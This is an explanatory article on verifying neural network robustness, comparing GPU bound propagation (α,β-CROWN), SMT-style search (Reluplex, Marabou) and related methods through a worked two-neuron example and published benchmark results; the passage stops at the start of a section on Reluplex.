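# Three ways to verify neural network robustness: GPU bound propagation, SAT-style backtracking search and abstract interpretation

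## What a robustness verifier must prove, and a small network to try it on

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in a given set, not just the ones someone has tested. It is needed because a slight change to an input can make a network give a wrong answer, which matters most where a wrong answer can kill people. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) takes its test case from aviation. The developers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, were exploring whether 45 networks totaling under 3 megabytes could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. This required showing that no combination of speeds and angles makes the networks give faulty advice.

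A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs, and the property it most often has to prove is local robustness.

### Local robustness

A classifier turns an input, say an image, into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Take an input that the network classifies correctly. The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, and the answer stays the same as long as every margin is positive. Now let each coordinate of the input move up or down by at most a fixed amount ε. The inputs within reach form a box around the original, the perturbation box. The network is locally robust at that input if

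margin(x) > 0 for every x in the box and every rival class.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines the margins over all rival classes into one number, the smallest margin at x, and requires it to stay positive throughout the box. Verification is then a minimisation problem, but the verifier only has to determine the sign of the lowest margin, not its exact value.

The definition covers one input and one ε, so a network that is robust at one photograph may not be robust at another. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

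### Why tests and attacks do not settle it

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks one input vector, while the box contains infinitely many. Running more tests does not solve this. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged these insufficient to rule out faults in a network, because its inputs form a continuum and a fault can lie between any two test points.

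An adversarial attack is a more targeted kind of test. The usual one, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the box, computes which direction lowers the margin fastest, takes a step that way, moves back into the box if the step left it, and repeats. If the attack reaches a point where the margin is zero or negative, that point is a counterexample, an input inside the permitted set that violates the property. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

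Zhou and colleagues built examples of such failures. They wanted to catch verifiers that declare a false property proved, and since verifiers often try an attack before they attempt a proof, the test needed counterexamples that attacks miss. They trained 26 small models to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the box while resisting attacks everywhere else. Then they attacked each model with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, ran a second package that combines several attack strategies, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that every attack had missed. In the two models where they measured it, the planted points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from an input that the network classified correctly, with inputs drawn from the range −1 to 1. The results show that strong attacks can miss counterexamples that exist, but because these networks are artificial, the count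 doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such counterexamples.

### Sat, unsat, sound and complete

The common vocabulary comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. The rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) define an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. The competition files describe the conditions a counterexample must meet. "Sat", for satisfiable, therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property is false. "Unsat" means that no input meets those conditions, so the property, such as robustness, is proved.

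A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". A complete verifier can also end without an answer if it reaches a time limit.

SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, gives up soundness. It samples inputs, uses an optimiser to refine the most extreme outputs, and reports unsat when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. They are unsound because the true range may extend beyond the one SobolBox found. A sound verifier has to use a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output.

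### ReLUs, and a network with two of them

The difficulty comes from the activation functions. A hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and in a ReLU network it outputs max(0, z). When z is positive the neuron is active and outputs z, and when z is negative it is inactive and outputs 0. Both behaviours are linear, so once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function and finding its minimum is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

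Over a whole box, though, some neurons change state. A neuron is stable if its z keeps the same sign throughout the box, and unstable if z can be negative or positive there. Stable neurons add no linear cases, but each unstable neuron can double the number, so k unstable neurons give up to 2^k cases.

This network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], so the input box is centred at (0, 0) with ε = 1.

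- z1 = x1 + x2, and a1 = max(0, z1)
- z2 = 2·x1 + x2, and a2 = max(0, z2)
- margin = 1.5 + a1 − a2

At the centre both neurons output 0 and the margin is 1.5. Both neurons are unstable, since z1 and z2 each take both signs in the box, and all four combinations occur:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Margin | Lowest value in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1.5 − x1 | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | 1.5 − 2·x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
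| active | inactive | 1.5 + x1 + x2 | 1.5 |
| inactive | inactive | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the second row, neuron 1 is inactive, so x1 + x2 is at most 0. Since x1 is at most 1, adding it to that sum shows that 2·x1 + x2 is at most 1. The true minimum over the box is therefore 0.5, which the network reaches along the whole edge where x1 = 1. The network is robust, and the correct answer to this instance is unsat.

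Four cases are no trouble. Each of the collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.

The figure 2^k is only an upper bound. In the example, each neuron switches state along a line in the plane, and two lines cut the plane into four pieces. Ten lines cut it into at most 56 pieces, far fewer than 2^10 = 1,024. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that with d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of linear pieces grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). This can be much smaller than 2^k for a controller with five inputs, but the bound doesn't help for an image with thousands of pixel values.

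### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the counterexample question for ReLU networks is NP-complete. The question is whether any input in a permitted set makes the network produce an output in a specified set. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and the usual assumption is that none exists.

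The statement was correct, but both halves of its proof had flaws, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

Katz and colleagues had proposed to show that the problem is in NP by guessing a counterexample, running the network on it and checking the output. But the input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that some counterexample can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess one bit for each ReLU, which marks it as active or inactive. These bits turn the network into a linear program, and solving that program completes the check. It follows that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

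The other half has to show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP. The route is 3-SAT, the question whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. Every logical variable becomes an input of the network, and a small gadget has to reject any input other than 0 or 1. The 2017 gadget let fractions through. The repaired one computes

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

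which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. (Katz and colleagues mended this half separately, in an extended version of their paper.) In their own longer version, Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, show how little it takes: the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights and constants come from just three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

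Robustness is the opposite question, whether *no* counterexample exists. That makes it coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Nobody knows of a comparably short certificate that no counterexample exists, and a proof of robustness may have to cover a great many cases.

Unless P equals NP, no complete verifier is fast on every ReLU network. The theorem doesn't rule out fast verification of the networks people train, and results on those are mixed. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances. One set of instances consisted of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, encoded as networks with gadgets much like the ones above, and four tools solved all 100. However, Ladner and colleagues also report a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about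 six image classifiers trained specifically to be robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, 2,994 timed out, and on the worst of the six networks 14% did.

Adding a little random noise to the weights does not make exact verification easy in general, so the hard cases do not all depend on exactly aligned weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considers independent noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, on every weight and constant. Even then, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Soltanalian states that this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Having few inputs does not make verification easy in general either. Froese and colleagues prove that,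 under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, enumerating the linear pieces is close to the best possible method in the worst case, so any verifier that does better in practice is exploiting some property of the particular networks it is run on.

### Interval arithmetic and the gap it leaves

Interval arithmetic, the sound method that needs the least computation, does no case analysis. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit uses the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

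In the example, z1 = x1 + x2 lies in [−2, 2] and z2 = 2·x1 + x2 lies in [−3, 3]. So a1 lies in [0, 2] and a2 in [0, 3]. The margin is 1.5 + a1 − a2, and its lowest conceivable value pairs the smallest a1 with the largest a2:

1.5 + 0 − 3 = −1.5.

The bound is sound because the true minimum, 0.5, is above −1.5. But a negative lower bound neither proves robustness nor provides a counterexample, so the verifier must return "unknown".

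Interval arithmetic loses precision here because the intervals for a1 and a2 don't record that both values depend on the same inputs. It therefore combines a1 = 0 with a2 = 3, which no single input produces. For a2 to reach 3, both inputs must equal 1, and then a1 is 2. If a1 is 0, x1 + x2 is at most 0, which limits a2 to at most 1.

Depth makes this much worse, since each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect on classifiers of handwritten digits by replacing some of the sharper bounds inside the network with interval bounds. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 with six layers.

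### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the standard way to close such a gap. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which starts with only the whole box. It takes a case from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin there. If the bound is positive, that case is finished. If it isn't and no counterexample turns up, the verifier splits the case in two and adds both parts to the list. It returns sat if it finds a counterexample and unsat if the list becomes empty. The result is sound as long as every bound is sound and the parts of each split cover the original case.

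There are two common ways to split. An input split cuts the box into smaller boxes. If we cut the example at x1 = 0, z2 is at most 1 in the left half, so a2 is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5. Interval arithmetic alone therefore verifies that half. In the right half, its lower bound on the margin is still −1.5, so that half needs more cuts. Interval arithmetic verifies any box whose two side lengths add up to less than 0.5, so a grid of 100 squares with side 0.2 is enough. The same grid over the 784 pixels of a small digit image would have 10^784 cells.

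An activation split fixes a neuron as active or inactive instead. If neuron 2 is inactive, a2 is 0 and the margin is at least 1.5, so that half is verified. If neuron 2 is active, interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −1.5, even after neuron 1 is also fixed as active. The margin is then exactly 1.5 − x1, and its minimum can be read off directly. Splitting helps only if the bounding step uses the linear expressions that the split provides.

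All three families of verifier split cases, but they recover the information the intervals lost in different ways. α,β-CROWN writes its bounds as linear functions of the inputs, so that shared terms can cancel, and computes them for many cases at once on a GPU. Marabou and NeuralSAT search through combinations of neuron states, fixing some states and backtracking when a combination proves impossible; NeuralSAT also records the combinations it has ruled out. PyRAT replaces the intervals with zonotopes, shapes that represent how a1 and a2 both depend on x1 and x2.

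## α,β-CROWN: linear bounds computed on a GPU

α,β-CROWN grew out of a series of papers that began with CROWN in 2018, and α and β are two sets of adjustable numbers that later papers added. Ladner and colleagues describe the core of the 2026 version as linear bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, combined with branch and bound.

### Two lines around a ReLU

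Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies somewhere in the range [l, u]. A stable neuron needs no approximation. If the neuron is unstable, with l below 0 and u above it, the verifier encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. Such a pair of lines is called a relaxation because it allows every output the ReLU can produce and some it can't. Neuron 2 in the two-neuron example has the range [−3, 3], so its upper line is 0.5·z2 + 1.5. At z2 = 0 the true output is 0, but the lines allow any value from 0 to 1.5.

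An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), lets the slopes differ. It sets the lower slope to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This change alone increased the distance that could be certified around an image by up to 26%. CROWN also handles curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the two lines.

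### Backward substitution: CROWN

The calculation starts at the margin and works back towards the inputs. In the example,

margin = 1.5 + a1 − a2.

A lower bound on the margin needs a lower bound on a1, which enters with a plus sign, and an upper bound on a2, which enters with a minus sign. So the verifier replaces a1 by its lower line and a2 by its upper line:

margin ≥ 1.5 + α·z1 − (0.5·z2 + 1.5) = α·z1 − 0.5·z2.

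Then it writes z1 and z2 out in terms of the inputs, as x1 + x2 and 2·x1 + x2, and collects terms:

margin ≥ (α − 1)·x1 + (α − 0.5)·x2.

Interval arithmetic never reaches this step, where part of what a2 takes away cancels against what a1 adds. The minimum of a linear function over a box needs no search, since each input simply goes to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. Here that gives −|α − 1| − |α − 0.5|. In general, if the final line is A·x + c and the box has centre x0 and radius ε, the bound is

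A·x0 + c − ε·(|A1| + |A2| + …).

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the same two steps at each layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's current coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, then multiplies by the layer's weights to reach the previous layer.

This method needs a range [l, u] for every ReLU. In the example, the ranges are exact because z1 and z2 depend linearly on the inputs. In later layers, CROWN finds each neuron's range by treating the neuron as the output and substituting backward from there. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, which is polynomial but much more than one pass through the network. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

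### Tuning the slopes: α-CROWN

With a lower slope of 0 for a1, the bound in the example is −1.5, no better than interval arithmetic. Any slope from 0.5 to 1 gives the best bound, −0.5. CROWN's rule sets the slope to 1 here because z1 has the symmetric range [−2, 2], so it finds a best slope immediately. In general it won't, because the rule treats each neuron separately and the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output.

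In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore made the slopes variables and tuned them by gradient ascent, a procedure now known as α-CROWN. The program computes the bound and its gradient with respect to the slopes, adjusts the slopes slightly to raise the bound, and moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. In the example, when α = 0, the linear bound is lowest at the corner (1, 1), where z1 = 2, so raising α by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.2. The bound keeps rising at this rate until α reaches 0.5, then stays constant. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, the result is sound no matter how many steps the program takes.

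The usual alternative at the time was a linear program. It keeps three inequalities for each unstable ReLU (a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the upper line), which form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. A solver then finds the lowest margin that satisfies all of them. In the example, this margin is also −0.5, and it occurs at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. At that point z2 is 1, and the triangle allows a2 to be 2 although its true value is 1.

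If both methods use the same fixed ranges, the best slopes always reproduce the linear program's optimum. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN, unlike the linear program, can also tighten the ranges. The slopes in early layers affect the ranges of later neurons, and tighter ranges give tighter lines, so gradient ascent can improve the ranges and the final bound together. A linear program has to treat l and u as constants, because the problem stops being linear once they become variables.

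### Making a split count: β-CROWN

A bound of −0.5 is still negative, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on neuron 1 first and keeps the ranges of z1 and z2 as they were. The best bound in each half is again −0.5, so both halves need a second split, on neuron 2. That makes four leaves. In every one of them both ReLUs are now linear, and the expression for the margin is exact:

| Leaf | Margin | Bound without β | Bound with β |
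|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 + x1 + x2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 2·x1 − x2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Two of the leaves fail without β, even though they no longer contain any approximation. In the third row, 1.5 − 2·x1 − x2 reaches its minimum over the whole square at (1, 1), but that corner is outside the leaf because z1 equals 2 there and the leaf requires z1 ≤ 0. Plain bound propagation uses the split to replace the ReLU with a straight line, then drops the condition z1 ≤ 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the method bounds each neuron independently and has no way to pass the split constraint along.

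At this point no neuron remains to split, so the search cannot continue. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete for this reason. To fix this, they called a linear-programming solver when the number of open cases exceeded a limit, which they set at 12,000.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for the solver. Take the third leaf again. Inside it z1 is never positive, so for any β ≥ 0 the product β·z1 is never positive either. Adding it to a lower bound on the margin leaves a valid lower bound for every point in the leaf:

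margin ≥ 1.5 − 2·x1 − x2 + β·(x1 + x2) = 1.5 + (β − 2)·x1 + (β − 1)·x2.

The minimum over the square is now 1.5 − |β − 2| − |β − 1|. At β = 0 this is the old −1.5. For any β from 1 to 2 it is 0.5, the true minimum of the leaf. The extra term acts as a penalty that raises the expression at corners that violate the constraint, such as (1, 1), until they no longer set the minimum. For a constraint of the form z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·z instead. This method is Lagrangian relaxation, and β is the multiplier.

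In a deep network, the change amounts to one extra term each time the backward pass goes through a ReLU layer, so a pass costs about as much as in CROWN. Gradient ascent tunes α and β together, and the result is the maximum of

g(α, β) over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0,

where g is the bound that the backward pass returns. Wang and colleagues proved that, with the ranges fixed, this maximum equals the optimum of the linear program with all the split constraints included. They also handle contradictory splits. If no input satisfies a leaf's constraints, increasing β pushes the bound up without limit, and the verifier discards the leaf once the bound passes zero. With β the search is complete without a linear-programming solver, although in most real runs it finishes or times out long before it has split every unstable neuron.

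### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting on neuron 2 first makes the example much shorter. If z2 ≤ 0, then a2 is 0 and the margin is at least 1.5 + α·z1, which a slope of 0 turns into 1.5. If z2 ≥ 0, the bound is

1.5 + (α − 2)·x1 + (α − 1)·x2,

and a slope of 1 makes its minimum 0.5. Two leaves are enough, and neither needs β. They do need different slopes, though. The first leaf's bound is positive only for α below 0.75 and the second's only for α above it, so no single slope proves both. This is why α-CROWN tunes the slopes again in each case.

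The order of splitting matters because the two neurons contribute differently to the error. The bound uses neuron 1's lower line, which passes through the origin, and neuron 2's upper line, whose constant term lowers the margin by 1.5. Splitting neuron 2 removes that term.

A branching heuristic estimates such differences with little computation. BaBSR, a widely used one, scores every unstable neuron by estimating how much a split would raise the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest score. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, computes the bounds that each split would give, and picks the candidate with the best bounds. In the example, FSB would compute two bounds of −0.5 for splitting neuron 1, and bounds of 1.5 and 0.5 for splitting neuron 2.

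FSB's trial bounds save more time than they take to compute. On the smallest of three image classifiers, Wang and colleagues needed an average of about 510,000 branches and 226 seconds per property with BaBSR, compared with 208,000 branches and 118 seconds with FSB. Other researchers trained a graph neural network to choose the splits for a solver-based verifier. On the same classifier, this cut the number of branches by almost half, but the average time fell only from 2,368 seconds to 1,794.

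### Why this replaced linear-programming solvers

The computations for different cases in branch and bound are nearly identical, since they share the same network weights and differ only in their ranges, slopes and multipliers. A GPU can therefore bound a whole batch with one sequence of matrix multiplications. Linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel this way, so older verifiers mostly worked through their cases one by one on a CPU. In 2020 Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 to 400 cases. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives the current figure as tens of thousands. That tutorial covers controllers, which have few inputs. For these, the tool usually splits the input region into smaller boxes, which tightens the lines.

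The comparison that Wang and colleagues published in 2021 is dated, but it shows how much faster β-CROWN was than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver. They tested 100 properties for each of three small classifiers of CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes), with a limit of one hour per property. On the smallest classifier, the linear-programming method averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties, while β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. On the deepest classifier, the linear-programming method averaged 2,751 seconds and β-CROWN averaged 5.7.

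On the smallest classifier, the solver-based method examined about 1,000 branches per property at over two seconds each, while β-CROWN examined about 208,000 at roughly half a millisecond each. The older method's figures came from its own authors, who used different hardware. That explains only part of the gap, because β-CROWN still averaged 249 seconds per property on a single CPU core.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues separates the ingredients. It used 200 images of handwritten digits and a network trained to resist attacks, with ε = 0.3:

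| Method | Images verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s |
| Linear program, ranges from CROWN | 3.5% | 22 s |
| α-CROWN | 14.0% | 2.7 s |
| Linear program, ranges from α-CROWN | 14.0% | 40 s |
| Branch and bound, α only | 66.0% | 49 s |
| Branch and bound, α and β | 70.5% | 21 s |

Attacks showed that at most 76.5% of the images could be robust. Semidefinite programming, a much tighter relaxation, had verified 43.4% on this network and took more than 20 hours per image.

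### The convex relaxation barrier

α-CROWN and the linear program stop at the same 14.0%, far below what is possible. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, had already explained why. The triangle is the tightest convex shape that contains the graph of one ReLU over a given range. So a method that relaxes every neuron separately, as a function of its own input z, can't do better than the linear program built from the triangles. CROWN belongs to this class, and so does DeepPoly, a closely related method from abstract interpretation. Salman and colleagues proved that approaching the problem from the dual side, through multipliers, runs into the same limit.

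They then measured how much existing methods could still improve before reaching this limit. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation of this kind exactly for a range of networks trained on digits and small photographs. This certified only a slightly larger distance around an image than a fast existing method did. The nearest counterexamples that attacks found were 1.5 to 5 times further out. Part of that gap may exist because attacks can miss closer counterexamples. But the experiment showed that a faster or better solver for the same relaxation could increase the certified distance only slightly.

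In the example, the barrier is −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5. Splitting gets past the barrier because a ReLU with a fixed state needs no relaxation. The barrier still limits the bounds in each case, so β-CROWN compensates for weak bounds by solving a very large number of cases. The other approaches to the barrier strengthen the bounds themselves.

One is to relax the weighted sum and the ReLU together, so that the enclosing shape depends on the neuron's separate inputs and not only on their sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes this route, and its fast propagation algorithm outperforms the strongest possible method limited by the barrier. For neuron 2 in the example, the upper line splits into two planes over the input square,

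a2 ≤ 1.5 + 0.5·x1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1.5 + 1.5·x1.

Using both raises the bound from −0.5 to 0. That is halfway to the true minimum, and not quite a proof.

A cutting plane is an inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. It can link several neurons, which the triangles never do. In the example, z2 = z1 + x1 and x1 ≤ 1, so z2 ≤ z1 + 1. The ReLUs preserve this bound, so a2 ≤ a1 + 1. Adding this inequality gives a margin of at least 0.5 without any split.

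Finding good cuts in a large network is the hard part. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to use general cutting planes, which it can get from a mixed-integer solver, a program that treats each neuron's state as a 0-or-1 variable. BICCOS instead derives cuts from the branch-and-bound tree. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it uses logical implications found in the tree, and the cuts tighten the bound at the root so that later branching can be shallower.

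*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared these versions on the same hardware. On the digit network from the table above, β-CROWN verified 71.0% of the images, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76.0%, which is half a percentage point below the upper limit set by attacks. On oval22, a set of hard instances from the competition, β-CROWN verified 66.7% and the two cutting-plane methods 83.3% each, though GCP-CROWN took about twice as long as BICCOS.

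For very small networks, a mixed-integer solver can compute tighter ranges for hidden neurons as well as supply cuts. Wang and colleagues used one this way on four fully connected digit classifiers with 100 or 200 neurons per layer. The solver took up 80% of the time budget before branch and bound began. Together, the two stages verified 69.9% of the images on the smallest network, compared with 16.0% for CROWN alone. Wang and colleagues note that the solver does not scale much beyond networks of this size.

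### Tighter ranges during the search: Clip-and-Verify

The example needed four leaves partly because the verifier kept the ranges fixed. Once it has assumed z1 ≤ 0, z2 can be at most 1, so the range of z2 shrinks from [−3, 3] to [−3, 1] and its upper line drops to 0.25·(z2 + 3). With β, the bound for that half is then 0.5, so it needs no second split. In the other half, z2 is at least −1, which raises the bound from −0.5 to exactly 0, so that half still needs one more split, giving three leaves in total instead of four.

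Verifiers were usually designed to forgo this gain. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing every range at every split took too long, so they computed the ranges once at the start, later updated only those of the split neurons, and used the time saved to explore more branches. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues report that propagating the bounds again can take 10 seconds per case for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Re-evaluating the stored linear bounds over a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

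Their method has two versions. Complete clipping improves a neuron's range directly, using the multiplier idea from β-CROWN. To find the largest z2 under the condition z1 ≤ 0, it looks for the β ≥ 0 that minimises the maximum of z2 − β·z1 over the box. In the example this maximum is |2 − β| + |1 − β|, which falls to 1 for any β from 1 to 2. Such a function is made of straight pieces, so the program can find the exact optimum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round of this took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU, against 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

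Relaxed clipping takes less computation. It shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains all points satisfying the constraint. In the example, the condition z1 ≤ 0 doesn't shrink the box, because it cuts the square along a diagonal and the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the whole square. The first bound on the margin, computed with a slope of 1, does shrink the box. It was margin ≥ 0.5·x2, so the margin is positive wherever x2 is positive, and only the half with x2 ≤ 0 remains to be checked. Recomputing the bound on that half with retuned slopes raises its minimum from −0.5 to −0.1 without a split.

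The largest effect in the paper is on lsnc, a benchmark for the stability of neural controllers. Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time fell much less, from the 115 seconds listed for α,β-CROWN without clipping to 84 seconds, because each remaining subproblem takes longer. On the collision-avoidance networks, the number of subproblems fell by 79%, and the tool verified 139 properties instead of 138.

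The clearest gain from clipping was on a stability proof for a network that steers a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish the proof within three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists Clip-and-Verify as that year's addition to α,β-CROWN.

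### Limits

Vorobyov and Ilyushin studied how GPU memory limits the method. The standard implementation needs the network's weights and the coefficient matrices of the backward pass on the same GPU. For a test network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, the weights took about 4 GB, and bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27 GB. Dividing both kinds of matrix between two GPUs halved the memory use, but in deeper networks it required loose interval bounds inside the divided layers. Dividing only the weights left every bound unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

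Neither approach solves the problem in branch and bound, where the slopes take up most of the memory. Each case in a batch has its own α for each unstable neuron, as in the two leaves of the example, and a separate set of these slopes for each quantity being bounded. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights between two GPUs didn't help, as each GPU peaked at 1,541 MB, compared with 1,537 MB when using one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes.

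Splitting makes the number of cases grow exponentially, so faster hardware only delays the point at which verification becomes infeasible. Even with complete clipping, the quadrotor proof went through 1.1 billion subproblems. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, the strongest combination in *Clip-and-Verify* proved 51.5% of the images robust, and attacks ruled out robustness for another 35%, leaving 13.5% undecided.

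**Other nonlinear layers.** A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but a sigmoid or a tanh doesn't. GenBaB, the component that extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, can split such a neuron at a chosen point s into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s. Each part is still curved and needs its own upper and lower bounding lines, so the bound may never become exact, however many times the neuron is split.

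The attention layers in transformers are even harder, because they multiply computed quantities together and each product needs its own relaxation. On the competition's vision transformer benchmark, Zhou and colleagues verified 59% of the instances with β-CROWN and 61% after adding clipping. No counterexample is known for the rest. Loose bounds are a likely reason those instances weren't verified, although the experiment doesn't rule out a lack of time.

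The best settings differ from one network to the next. Wang and colleagues chose a batch size for each model, from 4,096 cases for some small convolutional networks down to 8 for a residual network, and used the mixed-integer solver only on the smallest models. Tuning the ranges together with the final bound saved time on two of their three CIFAR-10 classifiers and took slightly longer on the third. Complete clipping was fastest on lsnc, but on nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, it took 2,846 seconds, compared with 1,166 for relaxed clipping. Neither paper measures how many fewer instances the tool would solve with a single configuration.

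## Reluplex and Marabou: case analysis inside a logic solver

α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin and splits when the bound is too weak. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published a year before CROWN, works the other way round. It searches for a counterexample, and proves the property by showing that the search cannot succeed. Marabou is its successor.

### From a network to a list of constraints

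The search needs a precise description of a counterexample, so the verifier negates the property and writes everything down as constraints. If m stands for the margin, the two-neuron example becomes:

- inputs: −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- weighted sums: z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = 2·x1 + x2
- margin: m = 1.5 + a1 − a2
- negated property: m ≤ 0
- ReLUs: a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2)

Values that satisfy the whole list are a counterexample (sat), and if none exist, the network is robust (unsat). Every constraint except the ReLUs is linear. With several rival classes, the negated property becomes an "or", since a counterexample only needs one rival to score at least as high as the correct class.

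SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are built for problems like this. The standard algorithm, DPLL(T), combines two programs. One searches through true-or-false choices, and the other checks whether the constraints chosen so far can all hold together in some theory, here linear arithmetic. If they can't, the first program undoes a choice and tries another.

This scheme can express a ReLU as "either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0", but the solver then has to work through the combinations of ReLU states. Katz and colleagues compared solvers on two of the collision-avoidance networks, using eight simple problems that all had a solution, with a limit of four hours each. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three within about a second and timed out on the rest, apparently whenever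 it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

### Repair first, split later

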